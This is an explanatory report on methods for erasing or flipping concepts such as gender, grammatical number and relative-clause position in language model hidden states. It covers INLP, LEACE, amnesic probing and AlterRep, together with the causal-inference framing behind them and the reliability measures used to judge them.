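# Flipping Concepts in Language Model Representations to Produce Counterfactuals

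## Concepts, hidden states and causal models: the terms needed

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Some of these numbers carry information about recognisable properties of the text, such as whether it describes a man or a woman. Researchers can remove that information inside the model, or flip it to the opposite value, and then look at what the model does. They often call the result a counterfactual, meaning a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. Whether the term is accurate depends on what they changed and what they held fixed.

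*Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from a short online biography of Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer: "He is admitted to practice before the courts in Florida." Does a language model that processes this sentence encode that its subject is a man? If someone changes that encoding, does the model's output change? And what would this particular sentence have been if the model had encoded a woman instead?

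These questions need different evidence. A classifier trained on the model's internal numbers can show whether gender is readable from them. An experiment that alters the numbers and runs the model again can show whether the output depends on them. Neither method shows what this particular sentence would have been, because a new run makes new random choices.

### From text to vectors, and from vectors to words

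In this literature, a concept is a property of a text with distinct values. Avitan and colleagues treat gender as a concept with two values and assume that every text has exactly one of them, which they call simplistic. Their texts come from Bias in Bios, a large collection of online biographies, each labeled with its subject's gender and one of 28 professions.

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("word" will do for both), and assigns each one a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the notation of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, each layer *l* applies a function to the output of the layer below:

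a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

The vector that a layer outputs is called a hidden state, or representation. Most work on flipping concepts uses the two terms interchangeably, but Joshi and colleagues reserve "representation" for a version of that vector re-expressed in other coordinates. A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers, often thousands. The hidden states for texts about men and texts about women form two clouds of points, which may overlap a lot or hardly at all.

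In a model that generates text, the last hidden state *h* determines a score for every word in the vocabulary. This score is the word's logit. The model computes it by multiplying *h* with a set of weights belonging to that word, adding up the products and adding a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(logit of the word) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

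Suppose a vocabulary holds only "He", "She" and "They", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one word at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position until it draws an end-of-text marker.

The same preceding words always give the same hidden states and logits, so chance enters only when the program draws a word. If a researcher alters the hidden state so that the logits of "He" and "She" trade places, "She" will have a probability of 0.67, but about one run in four will still begin with "He". The unaltered model would begin with "She" equally often. One run before the change and one run after it are therefore poor evidence of what the change did. The problem grows with the length of the text, because each drawn word becomes part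 of the input for the next one.

A text encoder takes a finished text and returns a single vector that represents all of it. Avitan and colleagues use the encoder GTR-base and average its word vectors into one vector per biography. Altering this vector produces another vector, not logits or text. Turning the altered vector into text requires an inverter, a separate model trained to reconstruct a text from its representation.

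The word "encoder" can mislead here because its meaning varies between papers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses "language encoder" for the part of a generating model that maps the preceding words to a hidden state, so changing that state can affect the next word. Avitan and colleagues define their encoder separately from any language model, although their definitions also allow an encoder built from one. This difference limits the conclusions a result can support. If flipping gender in a GTR-base vector changes the decoded biography, we learn something about how GTR-base stores gender and about the inverter, but nothing yet about how a model such as GPT-2 chooses its words.

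### What a probe measures

To find out whether hidden states carry a concept, researchers train a probe: a classifier that receives a hidden state and predicts the concept's value. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes

ŷ = σ(w · h + b)

where *w* is a vector of learned weights, *b* a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If ŷ is above one half, the probe predicts, say, "female", and below one half "male". The two predictions meet where w · h + b = 0. In two dimensions that equation describes a line and in three a plane; in thousands of dimensions people still say plane, or hyperplane. Hidden states on one side count as female and those on the other as male. The vector *w* stands at right angles to the plane, so it also gives the shortest way across, a fact that some flipping methods exploit directly.

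Joshi and colleagues describe a linear probe that predicts positive or negative sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy on texts it was not trained on. On their account, this shows that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that the model computes sentiment there or that anything later in the model uses the information. The probe cannot distinguish two models with the same separating plane, even if only one of them uses the concept downstream.

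The probe itself may also contribute to its accuracy. Joshi and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang (2019), who trained probes on random labels with no linguistic content and found that they could reach high accuracy on those too.

The lawyer's sentence illustrates the weakness because it contains the word "He". A probe can recover the subject's gender from any vector that preserves the words of the text, whether or not gender affects what the model does next. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, since a linear probe can miss information that a probe with a curved boundary would detect. Any claim that a concept is absent from some hidden states therefore needs to specify the kind of probe.

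### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

Probing finds correlations. To describe which variables depend on which others, and what would have happened if one had been different, researchers use the structural causal model, a framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the definition in four parts:

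- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- inner variables, whose values the model determines;
- one function for each inner variable, which computes its value from its causes and its own background variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

Each inner variable obeys vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for its causes ("parents") and uᵢ for its background variables, the noise terms. An arrow replaces the equals sign because the relation runs one way. Rain causes mud but mud does not cause rain, and an ordinary algebraic equation can't express that asymmetry.

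Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives in words an example that we can work through with invented numbers. Suppose a person's salary equals 30,000 plus 5,000 for each year of college plus a noise term *u*, which stands for everything else that affects pay and averages zero across the population. Joe had two years of college and earns 46,000, so his *u* is 6,000. If he had finished all four years, with the same *u*, he would earn 56,000. If a random group of people were sent to college for four years, their average salary would be 50,000, which is 6,000 less than Joe would earn because *u* averages zero across the group.

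Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and Joe's belongs to the highest.

**Association** is how observing one thing changes the probability of another, written P(y | x). For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and sales records are enough to establish this.

**Intervention** concerns what happens when someone acts, and is written P(y | do(x)). For example, we cannot tell from past records alone what would happen to sales if the shop doubled the price, because customers may react differently than they did when prices rose for other reasons. In a structural causal model, an intervention replaces one equation or fixes one value, and leaves the rest unchanged.

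**Counterfactuals** concern a particular case that has already turned out one way. P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been *y* had X been *x*, given that X was actually *x′* and the outcome was *y′*. An example is what Joe's salary would have been had he had four years of college.

According to Pearl, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. He illustrates the top level with a drug trial, because nobody can rerun the trial on the patients who received the drug to see how the same people fare without it. The formal distinction between intervention and counterfactual also applies to language models, even though anyone can run a model twice on the same prompt, because a second run with fresh random draws is more like testing a second patient than retesting the first.

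Ravfogel and colleagues turn a language model into a structural causal model. The inner variables are the language model's parameters, the logits and the words. The noise terms are random numbers, one for every vocabulary word at each position in the text, and together with the logits they determine which word comes out. Once the noise is fixed, so is the whole text. The noise must follow the Gumbel distribution for this scheme to match softmax sampling. Changing a hidden state or a parameter counts as an intervention, and the noise corresponds to Joe's *u*.

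### Three uses of "counterfactual"

Papers on language models do not all mean Pearl's third level when they write "counterfactual". The word has at least three uses.

The oldest and simplest kind of counterfactual is a copy of a text altered in one respect. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) looks up each gendered word in a dictionary of pairs, turning a sentence about a mother of two who works as a software engineer into one about a father of two with the same job. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses templates to build sentence pairs for gender, number and tense in English, French and German. In one pair, "Sam" leads to "he" and "Sarah" to "she". In the lawyer example, the altered copy is "She is admitted to practice before the courts in Florida."

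People can make such a copy without a language model. They decide which words carry the concept, so the copy's quality depends on their list. Avitan and colleagues object that biographies often convey gender in subtler ways than names and pronouns, so swapping the obvious words may leave much of the information about gender in place.

In another group of papers the counterfactual is a vector. The researcher alters the representation of the original text to try to get the one the changed text would have had, without writing the changed text. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) includes a check of this idea on single words. It takes GloVe vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of 300 numbers, switches the gender bias of a word's vector, and looks up the real words closest to the result. The nearest words were plausible opposites. The check covers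 a small set of words chosen because their gender bias is intuitive, so it illustrates the aim more than it tests the method. The aim is demanding, but in principle one can check whether it has been met by writing the "She" sentence, running it through the same encoder and measuring how far the altered vector is from the true one.

Avitan and colleagues use "counterfactual representation" more loosely, to mean a vector moved towards the other class's region, and they say that their causal language is informal.

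The last use, which matches Pearl's third level, is the outcome under unchanged noise. Ravfogel and colleagues ask what a given text would have been if the altered model had produced it with the same random numbers as the original. The definition does not guarantee a one-word edit. For the lawyer's sentence, the answer might be the "She" sentence, a different statement about a different court, or the original sentence unchanged, if the alteration did not shift the logits enough to change any choice. The definition also presupposes that the model produced the text. A biography from the internet had a human author, so the question makes sense only if one treats the model as its source.

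Ravfogel and colleagues call only this last kind "true" counterfactuals. That seems right as a reading of Pearl, but the other kinds are still useful. Someone testing a hiring system for bias wants two applications that differ only in gender, and doesn't need to hold a model's random numbers fixed. Researchers also disagree about what keeping the noise unchanged should preserve. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) objects that the token-by-token method favours the originally observed token regardless of what it means in the new setting, and proposes working at the level of meaning instead.

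From here on, this report calls the three uses "altered copy", "counterfactual representation" and "same-noise counterfactual". "String counterfactual" is a looser term for any text offered as what the original would have been. Avitan and colleagues use it for the output of an inverter, and Ravfogel and colleagues use it for the output of an altered model run with the original noise, so the term doesn't specify how the text was produced.

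## Erasing a concept and flipping it: what each test can show

A probe can't show whether a model uses a concept. To test this, researchers change the hidden state partway through the computation, let the model continue, and compare its output with that of the unaltered run. Erasure removes the concept, so that a specified type of probe can no longer distinguish "male" states from "female" ones. A flip gives the concept its opposite value.

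Two numbers are enough to show the difference. Let the hidden state be h = (3, 1) and the concept direction w = (1, 0). States with a positive first number count as male and those with a negative one as female. The state extends w · h = 3 units along the concept direction. Erasure subtracts that stretch once, and a mirror flip subtracts it twice:

erasure: h − (w · h)w = (3, 1) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 1)

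mirror flip: h − 2(w · h)w = (3, 1) − 6(1, 0) = (−3, 1)

Both formulas require w to have length 1, and the flip also requires the boundary to pass through the origin. The second number, which stands for everything else in the state, stays at 1 either way.

For real hidden states, w is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it from labeled texts. This estimation causes much of the trouble with both erasing and flipping.

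### Two ways to erase

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The nullspace of a linear classifier is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. In the example it is the vertical axis. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the hidden states.
2. Project every state onto the classifier's nullspace, as in the move from (3, 1) to (0, 1). The classifier is now useless.
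3. Train a new classifier on the projected states. It often succeeds, because several directions can each carry part of the concept.
4. Project again, and repeat until no new classifier beats the rule of always guessing the most common value.

The projections combine into one matrix, which can also erase the concept from new states. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension from the states.

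Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors. Beforehand, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still reached 85.0%. So INLP had hidden gender from linear classifiers, but nonlinear ones could still detect most of it.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaced the repeated training with a formula. The method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score for the group's average state. If the male and female average states are the same, their average scores are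 too, whatever the classifier's weights. Under a convex loss, such as the one used for logistic regression, variation around that shared average score cannot lower the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well.

Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the states least, measured by the mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average state. W rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which the rescaled states correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

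In the two-number example, LEACE also gives (0, 1) if the average state is (0, 0) and the two numbers are uncorrelated. If instead both numbers have variance 1, their covariance is 0.5, and the male and female averages differ only in the first number, LEACE turns (3, 1) into (0.5, 1). Because the second number has the same average for men and women, LEACE can keep the part of the first number that can be predicted from the second, which a plain projection removes.

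The guarantee is narrower than the phrase "all linear classifiers" suggests. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when two groups have equal averages, a linear score can still be informative, as measured by how well it ranks pairs. In an invented example, a score is 0 for every female state, while for male states it is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but a male state outranks a female one in three pairs out of four. If the groups were equally large, a cutoff at 0.5 would classify seven in eight states correctly. The theorem doesn't rule this out because accuracy is not a convex loss.

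### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned erasure into a test of whether a model uses a concept. Their inference runs as follows:

1. A probe can read the concept from the hidden states.
2. After erasure, it can't.
3. The erasure removed little else.
4. The model now performs its task worse.
5. Therefore the model was using the concept for that task.

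*Amnesic Probing* used INLP to erase six properties, one at a time, from BERT, a model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. It then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Because almost any damage lowers accuracy, one control deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed. Another control restored the true labels for the erased property and retrained the model's final layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the loss.

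In one version of the experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and got 94.1% right. Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb, conjunction and so on) lowered this to 61.9%, while random deletion lowered it only to 89.7%. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, erasure reduced accuracy most for grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" after erasure in place of "and", "of" and "a".

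Erasing information about phrase boundaries, by contrast, did not reduce word prediction accuracy, which was 94.2% with erasure and 94.0% without. Yet a probe could detect the beginning of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the same answer. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from erasure, although six is a small sample.

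Feder and colleagues developed CausaLM at about the same time to make a similar comparison. Their method retrains the model to make the concept harder for a classifier to detect in the model's representations.

The weak premise was that erasure removes little besides the target concept. One of the six properties was each word's grammatical role, which has 41 possible values. To erase it, INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional states. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting random directions also lowered it to 12.3%. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.67% in both cases, so the control could not distinguish the loss of grammatical roles from the loss of nearly everything.

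Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the test on three of the properties. Besides INLP and LEACE, they used mean projection, which removes one direction per class, found by comparing the class averages. The table gives BERT's word accuracy in percent after each erasure and, after the slash, its accuracy after the matching random deletion. Without erasure, accuracy was 94.12%.

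| Erased property | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.74 / 4.67 | 79.49 / 93.98 | 86.82 / 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.86 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 70.96 / 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 / 90.21 | 86.87 / 94.05 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

For two of the three properties, deleting random directions did more harm than INLP, so the INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. LEACE and mean projection do provide evidence that it uses them, but their effects are much smaller. Erasing grammatical roles with LEACE causes a drop of about 7 points, compared with 85 for INLP. Even this evidence is limited, because the random control matches the number of deleted directions but not how much the states vary along them.

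### When erasure changes nothing

A null result shows that the model doesn't use the concept only if the erasure removed every form of the concept that the rest of the model could use. Linear erasure can miss some of these forms, and the later layers could still use them because those layers are nonlinear.

Elazar and colleagues saw the problem in BERT itself when they erased coarse part of speech at one layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. With the words visible, erasing it at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, so the information had either returned or never been fully removed.

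The result on phrase boundaries therefore suggests only that BERT's final word prediction doesn't depend on phrase boundaries that are linearly readable in the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT processes this information earlier, and erasing it from some middle layers did reduce accuracy when the word was hidden.

### What a flip adds

Erasure tests whether behaviour depends on the information. A flip starts from a hypothesis about how the model uses it, and tests a prediction about the direction in which behaviour should change. Take "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The inference from a flip is:

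1. If BERT chooses the verb by the subject's number, changing the encoded number from singular to plural should make "lock" more probable than "locks".
2. The altered state encodes a plural subject and is otherwise like the original.
3. "Lock" overtakes "locks", and the reverse flip on plural sentences has the reverse effect.
4. Therefore BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

Random damage makes predictions worse in many ways, but it is much less likely to make BERT favour "lock" after one change and "locks" after the opposite one. Erasing number should at most remove BERT's preference between the two verbs, and badly damaging the state could do the same.

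Erasure can still test a direction when the concept's absence is an ordinary condition. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives models short descriptions of someone putting objects in boxes or taking them out. When an object has been taken out, a probe can find a "remove" tag in the hidden states. Erasing this tag amounts to flipping it, because an object without the tag is one that nobody removed. The researchers projected the states onto the probe's nullspace, as INLP does, and predicted that the model would list the removed object as still in its box while continuing to list the other objects. Only the tag at the object's own word had a causal effect.

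Gender and grammatical number have no natural "absent" value. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model predictions, likewise treats erasure as ill-defined for gender and occupation, but it applies the erasure method LEACE to disease detection, where a patient can lack a symptom.

### Altered states that match no text

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, make this objection to erasure using grammatical number. Flipping a noun's number corresponds to a real change in the text, such as "boy" becoming "boys". No English noun lacks number, so no sentence corresponds to the erased state. After erasure, the later layers receive input unlike anything in training, and we may learn little from their response about how they handle ordinary text.

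Some results in *LEACE* fit this worry. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of several models from 2023 and measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text. LLaMA-30B's loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96, while random erasure left it at 0.62. Pythia-12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Predicting from word frequencies alone, without any context, would give a loss of 2.66 on Pythia's texts. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should not do worse than that, so part of Pythia's loss probably comes from running on unfamiliar states. The experiment is good evidence that these models rely on something LEACE removed, but it is a poor measure of how much they rely on part of speech.

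The same objection can apply to flips. The mirror image (−3, 1) looks like an ordinary female state only if the first coordinate of female states is usually around −3. If it is usually around −1, the flip overshoots. Changing one coordinate and keeping the rest can also create combinations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with a disc in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

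Grant and colleagues then measured three common kinds of intervention, including one that moves states along the difference between two group averages. In each case the altered states lay farther from the natural ones than samples of natural states lay from each other. They call this difference harmless if the later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive on ordinary text. Even a successful flip can mislead, because those pathways could produce the behaviour that the hypothesis predicts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examines how to detect such cases, using interventions already known to be misleading or not.

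### Properties that come along

A concept direction can also include features that are correlated with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that it is hard to keep a probe from using features that are merely correlated with its target. If most nurses in a collection of biographies are women, a gender probe may give weight to signs of nursing. Flipping the state along the probe's direction then also moves it a little towards or away from nursing, and a hiring model's output might change because of that and not because of gender. Erasing the direction has the same problem. Deleting random directions will not reveal the problem, because they have no particular connection with nursing.

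Canby and colleagues measure both this problem and incomplete removal. They train separate validation probes on data that wasn't used to design the intervention, then apply them to the altered states. They make the target property and the other property independent in the probes' training data, so that neither probe can use one property to predict the other.

**Completeness** is how close the validation probe's output is to the intended result. After a flip to plural, the ideal output is plural with probability 1, so if the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. After erasing a concept with two values, the ideal output is 50:50. Completeness is 1 minus twice the distance between either value's probability and one half, so an output of 0.8 singular and 0.2 plural scores 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

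**Selectivity** measures how little the output changes for a property that should have stayed the same, here whether "keys" is singular or plural. To compute it, divide the change in probability by the largest change possible, then subtract the result from 1. If the probe gives "keys" a 0.9 probability of being plural before the intervention and 0.6 after it, the change is 0.3 and the largest possible change is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67.

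Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low. For example, a method that changes nothing would be perfectly selective but would still have low reliability.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences in which it had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Unaltered, it chose correctly 98.6% of the time. These are the scores in the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

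| Method | Operation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep pushes a state across the boundaries that INLP finds. The nonlinear flip methods train a neural network probe, then adjust the state, within a size limit, until the probe's prediction changes. RLACE finds the directions to erase by training an eraser against a classifier. The nonlinear flips were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

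The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative because both used the same classifiers. Completeness was 1.00 when AlterRep flipped the concept and 0.33 when INLP erased it using the same directions. Canby and colleagues attribute the gap to erasure itself, since the validation probes could not have learned from any real sentence what an erased state looks like.

A low completeness score can come from a probe's arbitrary response to unfamiliar input as well as from leftover information. Suppose an erasure made every state identical, and the validation probe gave "singular" a probability of 90% each time. Completeness would be only 0.2, even though no information about grammatical number remained. Canby and colleagues defend the 50:50 standard by arguing that the model, like the probe, has never been trained on altered states. This is a reasonable standard for an experiment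 that feeds the states back into the model, but it doesn't measure how much of the concept an adversary could recover. They found that two erasure methods did badly on one grammatical contrast in one model, and they didn't test LEACE, which removes far fewer directions than INLP when a concept has many values.

### Tests on newer models

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. It compares only flips, so it doesn't test whether flips still rank above erasure in these models. On the Wikipedia sentences, AlterRep's reliability for Llama was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for FGSM and 0.47 for PGD. For Pythia, AlterRep's reliability was 0.49, while FGSM and PGD both reached 0.61. The order that Canby and colleagues found in BERT's final layer therefore held for only one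 of the two models.

The paper's own method, HDMI, scored higher than all three, with 0.87 for Llama and 0.89 for Pythia. It trains no probe, and instead moves the hidden state in whichever direction most increases the logit of the wanted word, say "run", relative to "runs". This changes the verb efficiently but weakens the inference about grammatical number. A flip supports that inference when the researcher changes the number and then checks the verb. Because HDMI pushes the verb directly, the change of verb is no longer evidence. Researchers can still test whether a probe now classifies the subject as plural, and in most cases it did.

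*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) guards against this. It pairs fill-in-the-blank prompts that involve the same relation but different intermediate concepts and answers. The researchers remove one prompt's concept from the hidden states, add its partner's, and check whether the answer moves towards the partner's answer. They test each of 1,200 pairs both ways. They derive the concept directions before the trial and decide how strongly to add the new concept by measuring the unaltered partner prompt, so they can't tune the strength until the desired answer appears.

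## Pushing a hidden state across a linear boundary: AlterRep and its test on grammar

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced AlterRep, the linear flip that did best in BERT's last three layers. They wanted to know how BERT chooses a verb in sentences such as this one:

"The skater the officers love ___ happy."

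"The officers love" is a relative clause describing the noun "skater". The missing verb is outside the clause, so it has to agree with "skater", and the correct form is "is". Someone who thought the verb was inside the clause might match it to "officers" and write "are". Linguists call a noun like "officers" an attractor because it differs in number from the subject and can attract the wrong verb form.

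The concept in this experiment is whether a word is inside or outside a relative clause. Ravfogel and colleagues change the missing verb's encoded position, then check whether BERT predicts a singular or plural verb. If "are" becomes more probable, BERT was probably using the clause boundary to find the subject. Unlike HDMI, this flip does not push the verb directly toward singular or plural.

### Reversing the projections

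AlterRep starts from the directions w₁ to wₘ, which INLP finds by training one linear classifier at a time. Each direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. For a hidden state h, a positive score w · h means "inside a relative clause" and a negative score means "outside".

The hidden state h then splits into two parts:

h = hᴺ + Σ (wᵢ · h)wᵢ

The sum contains the projections of h on the m directions, which are the only parts of h that the classifiers react to. The remainder, hᴺ, gets a score of zero from every classifier. INLP erases the concept by dropping the sum. AlterRep keeps the sum, reverses the projections that have the wrong sign, and multiplies all of them by a positive number α. One formula produces a state that encodes "outside" (h⁻), the other a state that encodes "inside" (h⁺):

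h⁻ = hᴺ + α Σ (−1)^SIGN(wᵢ · h) (wᵢ · h)wᵢ

h⁺ = hᴺ + α Σ (−1)^(1 − SIGN(wᵢ · h)) (wᵢ · h)wᵢ

SIGN(x) is 1 if x is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The formula for h⁻ therefore reverses a projection only if its score was positive, and the formula for h⁺ only if it was negative. Absolute values give a shorter way to write the same thing:

h⁻ = hᴺ − α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

h⁺ = hᴺ + α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

Suppose h = (3, −2, 1) and INLP has found the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The two classifiers give h scores of 3 and −2, so they predict opposite classes. With α = 1, h⁻ is (−3, −2, 1) and h⁺ is (3, 2, 1). Each formula changes the sign of one of the first two numbers and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

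The shorter form also shows why every classifier now predicts the chosen value. Take any of the directions, wⱼ, and compute its score for h⁻:

wⱼ · h⁻ = wⱼ · hᴺ − α Σ |wᵢ · h| (wⱼ · wᵢ) = −α |wⱼ · h|

The term wⱼ · hᴺ is zero by construction. Inside the sum, wⱼ · wᵢ is 1 for wⱼ itself and 0 for every other direction, because the directions are at right angles. The score is therefore −α |wⱼ · h|, which is negative unless the original state lay exactly on the boundary, so the classifier predicts "outside" whatever it predicted before. The same steps give h⁺ a score of +α |wⱼ · h|.

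The proof assumes that the classifiers add no constant to their scores. With a constant, a state's mirror image can stay on the same side of the boundary. If a classifier computed w · h + 5, a state with w · h = 3 would score 8, and its mirror image, with w · h = −3, would score 2 and still count as "inside". The proof also covers only the classifiers that INLP trained, so it doesn't show how BERT's later layers, which are nonlinear, will respond to the new state.

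### How far to push

With α = 1, AlterRep produces an exact mirror image when every projection has the wrong sign. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, which turns the state (3, 1) from the earlier example into (−12, 1), well past the mirror image at (−3, 1). If ordinary states on the other side of the boundary have a first coordinate around −3, BERT's later layers will rarely have received anything like −12 in training.

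An α above 1 is useful when the state is already on the intended side of the boundary. Suppose BERT encodes the missing verb as outside the clause, with the state (−3, 1). With α = 1, h⁻ is identical to that state, so the intervention has no effect. With α = 4, h⁻ becomes (−12, 1), which encodes the same property more strongly. So for a verb outside the clause, h⁺ flips the encoded property, while h⁻ mostly amplifies it.

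Later researchers chose much smaller values of α. Canby and colleagues got AlterRep's best score for grammatical number with α = 0.1, and Khorasani and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.5. In AlterRep's original formula, α = 0.1 turns (3, 1) into (−0.3, 1), which is just across the boundary. This comparison is slightly uncertain because the formula in Canby and colleagues' appendix multiplies each score by h instead of w, which is perhaps a misprint. The proof holds for both −0.3 and −12, so it can't show which is closer to the state BERT would have computed for a different sentence.

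Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their experiment with other values of α and found similar trends. At α = 8, and to a lesser degree at 6, BERT also made more errors in sentences where the flip should have had no effect. They suggest that these larger values may push the hidden states too far from natural ones.

### Finding the directions and testing them

To train the classifiers, Ravfogel and colleagues used templates that produce 4,800 sentences for each of five kinds of relative clause:

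- an object clause, as in "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed";
- an object clause without "that";
- a passive clause, as in "the conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee";
- a passive clause without "that was";
- a subject clause, as in "the employee that welcomed the conspiracy".

Ravfogel and colleagues used the same words inside and outside the clause to keep the classifiers from learning to recognise particular words rather than the clause. "Book" is inside in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". They also put every verb in the past tense. Apart from "was" and "were", English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the directions were unlikely to encode the verb's number. INLP then found eight directions for each kind of clause in the 768-dimensional hidden states of BERT-base,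 the main model in the study.

The test used 1,750 sentences per construction, all with "is" or "are" as the main verb. The researchers hid the verb, ran BERT up to one layer, replaced the hidden state at the gap, and let the remaining layers run. They measured the probability of error:

P(error) = P(wrong verb) / (P(wrong verb) + P(right verb))

For example, if BERT gives "is" a probability of 0.46 and "are" 0.04, the probability of error is 0.04/0.50, or 8%. Before any change, BERT-base's average for sentences with an attractor was also 8%. The researchers repeated the test at every layer of six sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 24.

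If BERT uses relative clauses as English grammar requires, three predictions follow:

1. In sentences with an attractor, h⁺ should raise the probability of error and h⁻ should lower it.
2. In other sentences, neither should have much effect. Both nouns in "The officers that love the skaters ___ nice" are plural, so the right verb is "are" on either reading, and "The officer ___ nice" has no relative clause.
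3. If BERT encodes all relative clauses in the same way, directions learned from one kind should also work on the others.

### The effect on BERT's verbs

In BERT-base, the altered states had the expected effect in layers 5 to 8 of 12. Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of error by up to 14 points, in layer 7. Encoding it as outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, in layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. BERT had little room to improve, since it already gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in 95% of these sentences.

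Ravfogel and colleagues then looked only at the sentences that BERT got wrong. There, h⁻ lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points, again in layer 6, and made BERT switch to the right verb in up to 30% of cases. This is weaker evidence than the 14-point rise, because many kinds of disturbance could lower the probability of error in sentences selected because BERT got them wrong.

A rise of 14 points takes the average probability of error from 8% to about 22%, so the right verb still received most of the probability. Even a large push along the eight directions changed only part of what determines the verb. By contrast, when Canby and colleagues used AlterRep to flip the subject's number in BERT's final layer, the model went from nearly always choosing the right verb to almost never choosing it. But at the gap in the final layer, the subject's number may be almost the same thing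 as the choice of verb. The smaller effect of flipping the clause boundary is more informative about grammar, because that flip has to act through the rest of BERT's computation.

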